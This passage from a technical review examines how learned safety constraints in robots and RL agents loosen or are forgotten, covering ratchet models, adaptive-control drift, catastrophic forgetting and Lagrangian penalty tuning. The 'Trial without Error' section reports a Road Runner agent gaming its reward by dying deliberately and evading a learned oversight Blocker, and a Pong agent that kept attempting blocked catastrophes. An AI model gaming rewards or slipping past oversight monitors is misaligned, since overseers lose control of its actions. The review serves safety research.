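| 7 | 1 in 1,563 | 52.7% | 28.1% |

The system has a 53 per cent chance of getting through six stages without an accident, and the seventh stage is 64 times as dangerous as the first. Pooling the data from all the stages makes this increase hard to see. For 6,000 trials without an accident, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 2,000 on the chance of an accident per trial. This is lower than the actual chance in stage 7 because most of those trials took place under stricter versions of the constraint.

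The record is also weak evidence of whether the loosening did any harm. If the danger had stayed at 1 in 100,000, there would have been a 94 per cent chance of all 6,000 trials being clean. An engineer who initially thought it equally likely that the loosening was harmless or that the danger had repeatedly doubled should, after 6,000 clean trials, be only 64 per cent confident that it was harmless.

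The model assumes that trials are independent, every update does harm, the first accident stops the process, and the system learns nothing from near misses (which people often misread as reassurance). Real updates will often be harmless, so the table shows what a clean record can hide and does not predict what a typical system will do.

The pace of loosening turns out to matter more than the starting point. If each stage has *N* trials and each update multiplies the danger by 1 + *g*, the dangers of the completed stages form a geometric series. The chance of having had no accident by the time the danger reaches *H* is then

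$$P(\text{no accident})\approx\exp\!\Big(-\frac{N\,(H-h_0)}{g}\Big)$$

where *h*₀ is the starting danger, which hardly matters once *H* is much larger. With doubling every 1,000 trials, an accident becomes more likely than not only when the danger has reached about 1 in 1,400. Starting ten times safer postpones this by about three stages but does not lower the danger at which it happens.

Lengthening each stage from 1,000 trials to 10,000 limits how dangerous the system can become unnoticed. The chance of six clean stages falls from 53 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and about half of all systems have an accident within the first three stages, while the danger is still at most 1 in 25,000. Keeping the stages at 1,000 trials but raising the danger by 10 per cent each time, instead of doubling it, has the same effect. In both cases, however, it still takes an accident to stop the danger from rising.

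### What a blocked action cannot teach

Only an accident can correct the ratchet, because the system gets feedback only on the actions it permits. Theorists call this problem *apple tasting*, after a taster who can find out whether an apple is bad only by biting into it. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner can choose the order in which it considers the apples, but it still gets no feedback on any it rejects.

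False blocks can therefore last forever. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* proves this for a learner that refits its model after every round to the outcomes it has seen. In the proof, one case in ten belongs to a group that shares no features with the rest. The group should be accepted, but only by a small margin, so there is a substantial chance that noise in the initial data puts its estimate below the cutoff. The learner then rejects the whole group, and no later data can change the estimate.

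The proposed remedy is to accept a case whenever the estimate plus an allowance for uncertainty is above the cutoff. An older remedy is to accept a few cases at random that would otherwise be rejected, and to do this less often over time. Both make sense for a bank, which loses some money on a bad loan. SafeOpt subtracts the allowance instead, because a robot that added it would be testing speeds on people without knowing whether those speeds were safe.

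False admissions are corrected only after they cause harm. If a wrongly permitted pass has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hurting someone, the first injury comes after 1,000 such passes on average. The correction may also be weak, because a classifier trained on one injury in 1,000 passes would estimate the danger at 0.1 per cent, which may still be under its threshold.

### The hot stove effect

Bad outcomes can also make a learner too cautious. A cat that has burnt itself on a hot stove will avoid cold stoves too, and so never finds out that they are harmless. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the *hot stove effect*. They argued that people and organisations can seem averse to risk simply because they repeat what has worked. Learners stop trying an option that at first looks worse than it is, and this happens most often with risky and novel options.

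Suppose the robot measures its spare room at each new speed and gives up any speed whose first measurement is too low. If a speed is truly acceptable by one standard deviation of the measurement noise, the robot will still give it up 16 per cent of the time, and it will never discover the mistake because it stops measuring that speed. A speed that is too fast by the same amount also has a 16 per cent chance of passing its first measurement, but the robot keeps using it and soon discovers the mistake from later measurements. Denrell extends the argument in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* to learners that use a disappointing option less often instead of dropping it.

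Whether a constraint drifts towards looseness or caution depends largely on how often bad outcomes occur between updates. In the ratchet, the expected number of accidents per stage is the danger per trial times the number of trials, which is 0.01 in stage 1 and 0.64 in stage 7. When this number is far below one, nearly every stage passes without an accident and the constraint loosens. When it is near one or above, accidents come early, and a learner that reacts strongly to them will become too strict.

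The two tendencies can therefore occur together. If 100 warehouses ran the ratchet, about 53 would complete six stages with clean records and be about to enter the most dangerous stage so far. The other 47 would have had an accident, and some of them might now block safe passes. A single robot could also develop both problems, becoming too cautious in an aisle where it often brushes against boxes while going faster and faster past a blind corner where a collision is rare but severe.

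Denrell and March found that slower, less precise or more forgetful learning reduces the hot stove effect by encouraging risky and novel choices, but also makes the learner more likely to stay with options that are really bad. For a safety constraint, staying with a bad option means continuing to permit something dangerous.

### How much exploration a constraint needs

If a learner gets no information from blocked actions, it may have to try some dangerous ones to find the boundary. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, show that the learner can ignore most dangerous actions. They consider a controller that always takes the permitted action closest to the one it would prefer. Its constraint has to permit the best safe action in each situation and exclude the *critical set*, the unsafe actions that are at least as close to the preferred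 action as the best safe one is. Mistakes about other actions do not matter, because the controller never chooses them.

The learner can therefore take the action the controller chooses and correct the constraint whenever that goes wrong. Massiani and colleagues tested this on a simulated hovercraft with one state variable and one control. After 20 short episodes and 196 samples, the controller was safe starting from nearly every state where safety was possible. Its actions differed from the best safe ones by 2 per cent of the control range on average, although the constraint still excluded 43 per cent of the safe state-action combinations. The learner failed four times in the process, the last time in episode 15.

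Four failures are acceptable in a simulation but not among warehouse staff. That low number also depends on which actions the controller favors. A constraint that is good enough for one controller may permit many unsafe actions that this controller would never choose. If an online update changes which actions it favors, some of those unsafe actions join the critical set, and the system starts to take them even though the constraint has not changed. When Massiani and colleagues replaced the controller with one that acted at random, the learner had to map nearly the whole boundary.

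### Learning from safe examples alone

Demonstrations by a careful expert offer a way to avoid failures during learning, and they are good evidence of what is safe. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) points out that any safe state can be learned as safe, because some safe demonstration passes through it. But no demonstration passes through an unsafe state, so the learner has to infer danger from what the expert avoided.

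In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) make that inference by assuming that the expert takes the most efficient safe route, so any more efficient route must be unsafe somewhere. Their example is a grid of 25 squares, which has 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible sets of unsafe squares. Four demonstrations leave 256 of these sets, and ruling out every set that would make a more efficient route safe leaves three. No further demonstration could decide between those three, because every more efficient route passes through both or neither of the two squares still in doubt.

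A related theorem shows that if the system moves at most a distance Δ*x* per step, no number of demonstrations can let the learner prove a state unsafe unless it lies within Δ*x* of the edge of the unsafe region. Any route that goes deeper must first cross this outer shell, so knowing that the route is unsafe doesn't show whether the interior is. A robot that starts outside the region can avoid it if the shell is identified correctly, but the learner may be unable to prove the whole shell unsafe and then has to guess the rest.

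If the learner assumes that everything the expert did not do is forbidden, the result is safe but nearly useless. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, found that learning from a single task tends to produce such overly strict constraints, and they recommend demonstrations of many tasks that share the same constraint. Identifying the constraint exactly would, under their condition, require as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, and each policy must earn less reward than it would without the constraint. On a grid of 25 squares with eight possible moves, that means 200 policies. Because this condition is so demanding, Kim and colleagues aim for a policy at least as safe as the expert's rather than trying to recover the true constraint.

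The learned constraint also depends on the machine the expert used. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under ideal conditions, the learner recovers the states from which failure is inevitable rather than the failures themselves. An expert driver avoids trees, but also avoids being two metres from one at high speed, and the demonstrations look the same whichever the driver had in mind. If the robot's brakes wear out, a collision becomes inevitable from further away, and the old constraint permits states that are now unsafe.

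Storing the constraint as a penalty inside the reward does not solve this. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) show in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the combined reward may fail when the dynamics or the other constraints change.

The 2026 method of Zhang and colleagues also looks for a constraint that would make the expert's behaviour optimal. It treats variations on the demonstrations that earn a higher reward as violations. The proof that they are violations assumes that the expert is globally optimal and that the learner knows the reward, the true dynamics and the true value of each later state. Zhang and colleagues do not expect these assumptions to hold exactly. Their dynamics model comes only from the expert's data, so it is least reliable away from the demonstrations, where the variations lead.

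The method nevertheless did well in simulation. Across four mazes, its map of the unsafe region overlapped with the true one by an average of 71 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for an earlier method that also had access to possibly unsafe data. Overlap here is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. For this comparison, every method marked the highest-scoring 15 per cent of the map as unsafe, so the test did not measure whether a method can judge how much of the map to forbid.

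In a separate test with a four-legged robot, the true limit was at position −3. A version of the method that knew the form of the constraint put the limit at −2.05, which blocked some safe ground. The earlier method put it at −3.99, which allowed some unsafe ground. Zhang and colleagues link their method's error to demonstrations that were further from optimal.

All these methods assume that the demonstrations are safe. An online system could break that assumption by adding its own accident-free runs to the demonstrations. In Chou and colleagues' formulation, every square on a demonstrated route counts as safe, so a single lucky run past a blind corner would permanently mark that corner as safe, whereas even the ratchet requires 1,000 clean trials.

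## Do learning systems lose track of dangers they no longer meet?

The ratchet loosened its constraint because its update rule treated clean trials as evidence of safety. A constraint can also loosen without such a rule, because a system that has learned to avoid a danger stops collecting data about it, and later updates may overwrite what it learned. Control engineers were analysing a version of this problem by the 1980s, and deep reinforcement learning researchers encountered it again about thirty years later.

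### Quiet periods in adaptive control

An adaptive controller keeps a mathematical model of the machine it runs, re-estimates the model's parameters from new measurements, and uses the estimates to choose its next input. This works only if the signals vary enough to reveal every parameter. Let φₖ be the vector of recent inputs and outputs at step *k*. The signals are *persistently exciting* if the sum of φₖφₖᵀ over every window of some fixed length is positive definite, which means that every combination of parameters is tested within each window. An input that combines *m* sine waves can determine 2*m* parameters, while a constant input can determine only one.

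Hovd and Bitmead simulate a simple machine with a constant input in *Directional Leakage and Parameter Drift*. At each step, the machine's output is *b* times the last input minus *a* times the last output, and the true values of *a* and *b* are both 0.7. With a constant input, the data determine only the ratio of output to input once the machine has settled, *b*/(1 + *a*), which is about 0.41. Any pair of values with that ratio fits the data equally well, including *a* = −0.9 and *b* = 0.041. In the simulation, the estimates of *a* and *b* quickly reach a pair with the right ratio, and then measurement noise pushes them from one such pair to another, which is called *parameter drift*.

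The model's predictions stay accurate during the drift, so the controller keeps working until the estimates come close to values that imply the input has no effect, here *a* = −1 and *b* = 0. Suppose the estimates have reached −0.9 and 0.041, and the controller aims to shrink any error to 70 per cent of its size at each step. According to the model, this takes an input of −4.9 times the error. On the real machine, that input turns every error into one about four times as large in the opposite direction. Engineers call this *bursting*. A burst supplies the varied data that was missing, so the estimates return to reasonable values and the drift starts again.

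The quiet period can be very long. In another of Hovd and Bitmead's simulations, the controller had to estimate five parameters while following a signal that could determine only four. The estimates drifted over two million samples, yet control was about as good as in a version without drift, so monitoring performance alone would not have revealed the problem.

The warehouse robot could have the same problem. Suppose it predicts its stopping distance from a reaction delay and a braking rate. The true values are 0.2 seconds and 2 metres per second squared, so at 0.8 metres per second it stops in 32 centimetres. A delay of 0.3 seconds and a braking rate of 4 metres per second squared would give the same distance, so if the robot always drives at 0.8, its measurements can't distinguish the two pairs. At 1.4 metres per second, the true stopping distance is 77 centimetres, but the second pair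 predicts 67. If the estimates drift to the second pair, the constraint will let the robot pass 10 centimetres too close at that speed, and the error won't show up at the usual speed.

### Forgetting on purpose

An engineer could prevent drift by ending the updates, but then the controller could not adjust to worn brakes. Ordinary least-squares estimation has a similar drawback, because each new measurement counts for less as data accumulate, until the estimator practically switches itself off. Engineers therefore discount old data by a *forgetting factor* ρ, slightly below 1. For a single parameter, *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* (2020) gives the recursion

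$$P_{k+1}=\frac{P_k}{\rho+P_k\,\varphi_k^2}$$

Here *P* determines how strongly a new measurement moves the estimate, and φ is the size of the signal that carries information about the parameter. With φ at 1 and ρ at 0.99, *P* settles at 0.01, and each measurement moves the estimate by 1 per cent of the prediction error. If φ drops to 0, *P* grows by a factor of 1/0.99 at every step. After 500 steps it is about 152 times as large (0.99⁻⁵⁰⁰), and the next measurement with φ at 1 moves the estimate by 61 per cent of the prediction error, so a single noisy reading can outweigh hundreds of earlier ones.

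The estimate does not change during those 500 steps, so someone who checked only its value would miss the problem. *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation* (2020) calls this problem *estimator windup*. Hovd and Bitmead deal with it by capping *P*. *SIFt-RLS* (2024) instead discounts old data only in the directions where new data arrive, so it keeps information about an untested parameter until new data replace it.

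### The classical remedies

Tsakalis (1997) proves in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* that even small disturbances can cause large bursts in a wide class of estimators. Suppose a machine's output is its input times an unknown number, which is really 1, plus a disturbance. If the input is 0.1 and the disturbance adds 0.3, the output is 0.4, and the estimator settles on 4 for the unknown number. When the disturbance ends and the input rises to 1, the model predicts an output of 4, but the actual output is 1. A disturbance a tenth as large would cause the same error if the initial input were also a tenth as large. The size of the worst burst therefore depends mainly on how far the estimate can drift and how large the input later becomes.

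One remedy is a *dead zone*, which suspends updates while the prediction error is small. This reduces drift because the estimates can move only during updates, but it makes the model less accurate and requires the designer to know how large the disturbances can get. Tsakalis proves that a dead zone gives no useful limit on the peak error if the machine changes during a quiet period. The true parameters can then move without affecting any prediction, so the estimator has nothing to react to.

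*Leakage* continually pulls the estimates towards reference values chosen in advance. Strong enough leakage stops bursting, but it biases the model, since the reference values are rarely right. Hovd and Bitmead therefore apply leakage only in the directions that are not tested by the data. In their simulations, this stopped the drift without making the other estimates less accurate. For a safety constraint, one could choose strict reference values, so that the system would slowly go back to forbidding whatever it had not tested recently, though it would also block more safe actions.

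*Projection* keeps the estimates inside a region that the designer believes contains the truth, but they can still drift to the worst point in that region. Tsakalis simulated a controller with such a region, alternating quiet phases of 85 time units with active phases of 15. The controller burst at the start of each active phase. A dead zone made the bursts much smaller but increased the average error. Shrinking the region whenever data ruled part of it out gave the best results, but the guarantee for this method holds only if the machine doesn't change.

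Engineers can also inject test signals to keep the data informative. These signals disturb the machine, and for a robot among people, the most informative one might be a pass close enough to be dangerous. They can also fail to prevent drift. *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation* (Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly, 1985) shows that parameters can drift despite persistent excitation if too much of the signal's energy lies at frequencies where the system's response is too far out of phase with its input.

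Anderson (2005) concluded in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* that practitioners had good reason to distrust adaptive control, and that bursting was one of several failures that had not been immediately apparent.

### Dangers that leave the replay buffer

Deep reinforcement learning replaced the controller's handful of parameters with a neural network. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the total future reward of each action in each state and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It trains on random samples from a *replay buffer*, which typically holds a recent stretch of its experience. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018, first circulated in 2016), Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues argue that such an agent is bound to repeat its worst mistakes.

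If the buffer holds the last million steps and the agent learns to avoid falling, then a million steps later the buffer contains no falls. Keeping all past experience only slows the forgetting. If 200 of 10 million stored steps are falls and each update samples 32 steps, a fall appears about once in 1,560 updates. All the other updates adjust the same network for other states. Neural networks that train on new data often lose what they learned from old data, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Once the estimate of the danger has faded, nothing prevents the policy from returning to the dangerous states. An agent that stores a separate value for each state in a table doesn't have this problem, because updating one entry doesn't change the others.

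To show the effect in isolation, Lipton and colleagues built a game called Adventure Seeker. The player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, starts somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75, and moves about 0.01 left or right each turn, with some random noise. The reward each turn equals the position, so it grows as the player climbs, but going past either end means a fatal fall. A good policy moves right below some threshold and left above it. The DQN quickly learned to avoid falling, but after further training it always moved right. On Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the DQN settled into a constant rate of failure.

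Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network that estimates the probability of a catastrophe within the next few steps. After each catastrophe, the states just before it go into a danger buffer that the agent never empties, which is affordable because catastrophes are rare. Other states go into a safe buffer. Each training batch for the fear model takes half its states from each buffer, so the share of dangerous examples stays at one half however long the agent has behaved well. The Q-network then learns from the modified target

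$$y=r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s')$$

where *r* is the reward, *s*′ is the next state, *F* is the fear model's estimate, and λ sets how heavily fear counts against reward. In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs.

Lipton and colleagues also prove a limit on how much fear can reduce the average reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most ε, the average reward falls by at most λε. For an ε of 0.01, this limit is 0.005 with the λ of 0.5 that they used for Atari games and 0.4 with the λ of 40 that they used in Adventure Seeker. A limit of 0.4 is a weak assurance when rewards cannot exceed 1. The theorem does not limit how many catastrophes remain.

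In the Atari game *Asteroids*, the fearful agent earned more reward and lost fewer lives than the ordinary DQN. In *Seaquest*, it also earned more reward but lost lives at a similar rate. Lipton and colleagues suggest it may have found a strategy in which losing lives was worth the reward. If so, the agent still had its estimate of the danger and accepted the penalty, which is a different problem from forgetting.

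Lipton and colleagues' most surprising result is that an ordinary DQN did no better when they sampled catastrophic states preferentially during training. The loss of dangers from the buffer therefore can't be the whole explanation. They think the agent also needs a notion of a danger zone around the catastrophe. This seems plausible, because replaying a catastrophe mainly corrects the value of the last step, while the fear model penalises the steps leading up to it. Their Cart-Pole runs give some support. When the fear model reacted only in the last five moves before a failure, it was too late to save the pole, so they widened the zone to 20 moves.

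Researchers still use the idea. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez and Sahin (2025) store frightening experiences in a memory attached to the network. They found that changing the fear threshold could produce behaviour resembling an anxiety disorder. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains a driving agent to keep its average fear below a limit.

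### An agent that kept trying

Most evidence of forgetting comes from agents that experience the consequences of their mistakes. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) instead studied an agent that a human prevented from acting on its worst choices. For about four hours, the human watched the agent learn the Atari game *Pong*, blocked every attempt to move the paddle into a forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen, and penalized the agent for each one. A separate network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate the human's decisions and took over for the rest of training.

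The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in *Pong*, but even after the agent had mastered the game, it kept trying to enter the catastrophe zone about once per hundred episodes. A comparison agent that was penalized but not blocked also kept causing catastrophes at a low, steady rate, even though the penalty was larger than any reward it could earn in an episode.

The agent chose its actions partly at random, so it might have attempted catastrophes by chance, or continued learning might have been undoing its caution. Saunders and colleagues tested these two likely explanations by switching off the randomness, the learning, or both.

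| Choice of action | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Partly random | 0.0001 | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Always the top-ranked action | 0.0001 | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Partly random | 0 | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the top-ranked action | 0 | 0 (0) |

The catastrophe rate fell only when Saunders and colleagues set the learning rate to zero. Removing only the randomness in the agent's choice of actions raised it, perhaps because an agent that always takes its top-ranked action will repeat a catastrophic one whenever it ranks that action first. The probability that the trained agent assigned to a catastrophic action varied between about one in a billion and 0.3.

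That range also limits what the table can show. A frozen agent keeps whatever probability of attempting the catastrophe it had when learning stopped. If it were frozen at the wrong moment, it would make the attempt almost a third of the time it faced that choice, so switching off learning is safe only if someone checks which version they are keeping.

Later work helps explain how a network's behaviour can swing so far. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) found that a few updates can change an agent's preferred action in a large fraction of states. It studied agents that learn action values, as a DQN does, while the *Pong* agent learned its policy more directly. However, *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes churn in policy networks too, where training on one batch can change the outputs for states outside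 it.

The Blocker was no longer learning, so it couldn't forget dangers, but it could still miss them. In *Road Runner*, where the forbidden outcome was dying on the first level, an early version of the Blocker worked well until about 16 million frames into training. The agent then discovered that it could collect more points by waiting in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer to kill it, because dying let it repeat an easy level. The Blocker probably missed this because the corner looked unlike its training examples. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the Blocker, which reduced the average from 0.002 deaths per frame to 0.0001.

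They also calculated how much human time it takes to train such a Blocker. In *Pong*, the Blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophic actions. One observation in 166 was such an example, and the human spent 0.8 seconds on each observation, so collecting the examples took a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was an example. Collecting 120 examples from that agent would have taken about 110 days. An overseer who starts collecting evidence after an agent has become careful will therefore find very little.

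### When the constraint itself forgets

In these experiments, the policy returned to the danger. *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (Peng and Billard, 2024) describes how a learned constraint can also lose track of dangers. Its method is a form of inverse constrained reinforcement learning in which a neural network represents the constraint, and each round updates the policy and then the constraint.

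They explain the problem with a rectangular obstacle. In the first round, the policy cuts through the left side, the demonstrations do not, and the constraint learns to forbid that side. The policy then moves elsewhere, so the next round contains no data from the left side, and noise and approximation errors can make the constraint permit that side again. The risk is greater in the third round, when the policy nearly matches the demonstrations. Almost identical states are then labeled both safe and suspect, and these conflicting labels can push the constraint in a nearly random direction.

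Peng and Billard call this *constraint forgetting*. It fits the definition of erosion exactly, because the constraint permits more unsafe states even though the obstacle has not moved. Their remedy resembles the danger buffer. In each round, they save the states that the constraint rates as most likely to be forbidden and keep training on them afterwards. As in Lipton and colleagues' work, the problem does not arise when the constraint is a list of forbidden grid squares, because the method never removes a square from the list.

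### Where the analogy breaks

The drifting controller and the forgetful agent go through a similar cycle. While things go well, the system stops receiving the data that would keep it accurate, and it receives them again only after a failure. Some of the remedies are also similar. For example, a danger buffer and *SIFt-RLS* both preserve old information where no new information arrives.

The causes of the movement differ, though. In a linear estimator, noise and disturbances move the parameters that the data leave undetermined. In a neural network, the weights that encode a danger are also used for other states, so training on those states can change the estimate of the danger directly. This can happen within a few updates, and the estimate can keep moving in one direction. In Adventure Seeker, the reward rises all the way to the edge, so an agent that generalises from recent safe steps will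 tend to overrate the next step to the right.

Engineers can also check which combinations of a linear estimator's parameters recent data have left untested. They sum the matrices φφᵀ over a recent window and look for directions with eigenvalues near zero. No equally simple calculation shows which dangers a large network is about to forget. The only direct check is to test the network on the dangers themselves, as engineers do with a frozen reference set.

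Recovery is also less reliable for learned safety constraints than for adaptive controllers. A burst of oscillation gives a controller many informative measurements, and its estimates usually improve at once. A robot that injures someone may get only a few seconds of relevant data, which the next thousand uneventful shifts can dilute. Deliberately exciting the system to gather more data is also harder to justify when it means approaching the accident that the constraint should prevent.

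### Do current agents still do this?

Lipton, Saunders and their colleagues trained small networks from scratch, and their experiments are now mostly of historical interest. Newer tests have had mixed results.

Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025), in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods*, trained simulated running robots under a speed limit and removed or restored some of their limbs every million steps. An agent trained with constrained policy optimization, a standard algorithm for learning under constraints, kept its violations small but forgot how to run well. The small violations are weak evidence that it remembered the constraint, because a robot that runs badly rarely breaks a speed limit.

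*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) added a task without this shortcut. A robot arm had to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer, then repeat the sequence, without tipping a coffee mug in its way. When the task changed from the faucet to the button, the CPO agent's violations rose sharply, although the rule about the mug had not changed. They rose again when the button task returned.

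The second spike is better evidence of forgetting than the first, since the agent had already learned to push the button safely. But the mug was on the table in all three tasks, so the agent never stopped meeting the danger. The experiment shows that a change of task can disrupt a learned precaution, which is closer to interference between tasks than to forgetting a danger that is no longer present. An agent designed to protect both earlier skills and safety showed no such spikes, but it completed only 14 per cent of its tasks, compared with 85 per cent for CPO. *SafeAdapt* (2026) also found that agents in small grid worlds could forget safe behaviour while adapting to a new task.

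The best evidence against forgetting comes from much larger models. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train vision-language-action models on one task after another, with no special measures against forgetting. These models turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, and had already been trained on large datasets. On two sets of tasks, success on earlier tasks fell by an average of only 0.3 and 1.0 percentage points, and on a third it rose by 2.4. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) likewise reports little forgetting in these models.

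Hu and colleagues attribute the result to three things together: a large pretrained model, training on the model's own current behaviour, and updates restricted to a small set of added weights. Forgetting increased significantly when they removed any one of these. Catastrophic forgetting is therefore not inevitable in a network that keeps learning, and the 2017 figures from *Pong* are a poor guide to how fast a modern robot would forget.

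However, Hu and colleagues measured whether robots completed their tasks, and a robot can complete a task while passing too close to someone. A precaution may also be easier to lose than a skill. Picking up a bowl draws on abilities that appear throughout the training data, whereas a precaution learned from two near misses at one blind corner may have little support elsewhere in that data. Similarly, a language model that trains on its own outputs might keep its skills but lose some of its refusals.

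## Does pressure for reward push a learned constraint outward?

Forgetting can move a constraint in either direction, but pressure for reward mostly moves it outward. The warehouse robot earns more reward by passing people quickly, and its constraint matters only where it rules out an action that would have earned more reward. The pressure can loosen a constraint in three ways. An update rule may target a fixed rate of harm, and so relax the constraint whenever the system causes less harm than that. A policy may settle on actions whose danger the constraint underestimates. Or developers may weaken whatever was holding the system back by adding users' approval to the reward.

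### Tuning to a target rate

Engineers rarely know the right penalty weight λ in advance, so many algorithms adjust it after each batch of episodes. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, give the usual rule as

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+K\,(\hat J_k-d)\big)$$

Here Ĵₖ is the average cost per episode in batch *k*, *d* is the cost limit and *K* is the step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for violating the constraint, which rises while the cost is over the limit and can fall once the policy is safely below it.

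Suppose the limit is 1 accident per 1,000 episodes and each batch has 100 episodes. A batch with one accident has an average cost of 0.01, so λ rises by 0.009*K*. A clean batch lowers λ by 0.001*K*, so nine clean batches cancel the rise from one accident. While λ is above zero, it holds steady in the long run only if accidents happen at exactly the rate the limit allows.

A policy that is much safer than the limit will become less safe if riskier behavior earns more reward. At 1 accident per 100,000 episodes, 999 in 1,000 batches have no accidents, so λ falls almost without interruption. As λ falls, the penalty for accidents shrinks and the policy takes more risks, until accidents reach the limit or λ reaches zero. If λ reaches zero and accidents are still below the limit, the most rewarding policy was safe enough without a penalty.

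Whether this is erosion depends on what the designer meant by the limit. If one accident per 1,000 episodes is acceptable, the relaxation is intended. But if the designer set that rate as a worst case and hoped for far fewer accidents, the rule will still let them rise to the limit. Unlike the ratchet, the relaxation eventually levels off, because accidents raise λ again in proportion to how often they happen.

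In practice the cost tends to swing around that point. The rule adds up all past gaps between the cost and the limit, which makes it an integral controller. λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks only when the cost has come back down to the limit. The policy then becomes safer than it needs to be, and λ falls until the cost climbs back to the limit. Stooke and colleagues saw such oscillations, or a slow recovery from an overshoot, in most of the environments they tried in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards to avoid.

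A larger step size removed the oscillations, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. Stooke and colleagues instead added two terms, which turn the rule into a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller:

$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\partial\big)$$

Δ is the current gap between cost and limit, *I* is the accumulated gap, and ∂ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The proportional term (Δ) makes the penalty respond at once, and the derivative term (∂) can raise it before the cost reaches the limit. In their tests, the proportional term damped most of the oscillations and the derivative term prevented overshoot.

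Those robots had limits of 25 to 200 units of cost per episode, so every batch contained plenty of cost to measure. When accidents are rare, the measured cost stays at zero until the first one, so the derivative term has no gradual rise to respond to.

Later results were also less favourable. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the PID rule and the plain one, even after much tuning. On one task, the PID version had an average cost of 13.7 per episode, but the worst 1 per cent of episodes cost 83 or more, which a rule based on average cost does not prevent. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how much of training broke the constraint. On a simulated task called CarPush, with the standard learning algorithm PPO, the figure was 68 per cent for the plain rule, 62 per cent for PID and 42 per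 cent for the paper's own method. That method estimates how changes in the policy are disturbing the cost, and it tightens the limit gradually instead of imposing it at the start. Because these agents were unsafe when training began, the figures show how loosely the penalty enforces a limit, but not how far a system that started out safe would drift.

### A threshold that relaxes after good predictions

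*Adaptive conformal inference* applies nearly the same arithmetic to a threshold. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed it for forecasts in a changing world, such as how volatile a share price will be tomorrow. At each step the method gives a range that should contain the next value, then checks whether it did. The user picks a target error rate α, and the method adjusts a working value αₜ:

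$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\eta\,(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)$$

The error errₜ is 1 if the range missed and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. A lower αₜ gives a wider range. If the target miss rate α is 0.1, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.9η and a hit raises it by 0.1η, so nine hits cancel one miss. The method is designed to narrow the range after a run of hits, because the target is to miss 10 per cent of the time and a range that never misses is wider than necessary.

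Gibbs and Candès prove that after *T* steps the average error rate differs from α by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\eta}{T\,\eta}$$

With their step size of 0.005 and an α of 0.1, this is 181/*T*, or 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 steps. The proof needs no assumptions about the data because, if misses accumulate, αₜ falls below zero, the range becomes infinite and the next prediction cannot miss.

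The guarantee covers only the average over time, so it does not ensure reliable predictions at any particular time. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) point this out in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, and add that useless predictions can satisfy the guarantee. For example, a forecaster who says "anything could happen" nine times and then names an impossible value has an error rate of exactly 10 per cent. A robot could likewise meet its target while making all its errors at one blind corner. The guarantee also takes a long time to become useful for rare events. With a target of 1 in 1,000 and the same step size, the bound takes about 200,000 steps to shrink to the size of the target.

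Online conformal prediction needs none of the assumptions that make SafeOpt hard to trust. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) combines the two methods. Its algorithm needs no bound on the norm of the safety function, but the operator has to accept some share of unsafe trials. If that share is 10 per cent, five of 50 trials may be unsafe, whereas SafeOpt aims for none. This seems acceptable if an unsafe trial only wastes a little money, but not if it means hitting someone.

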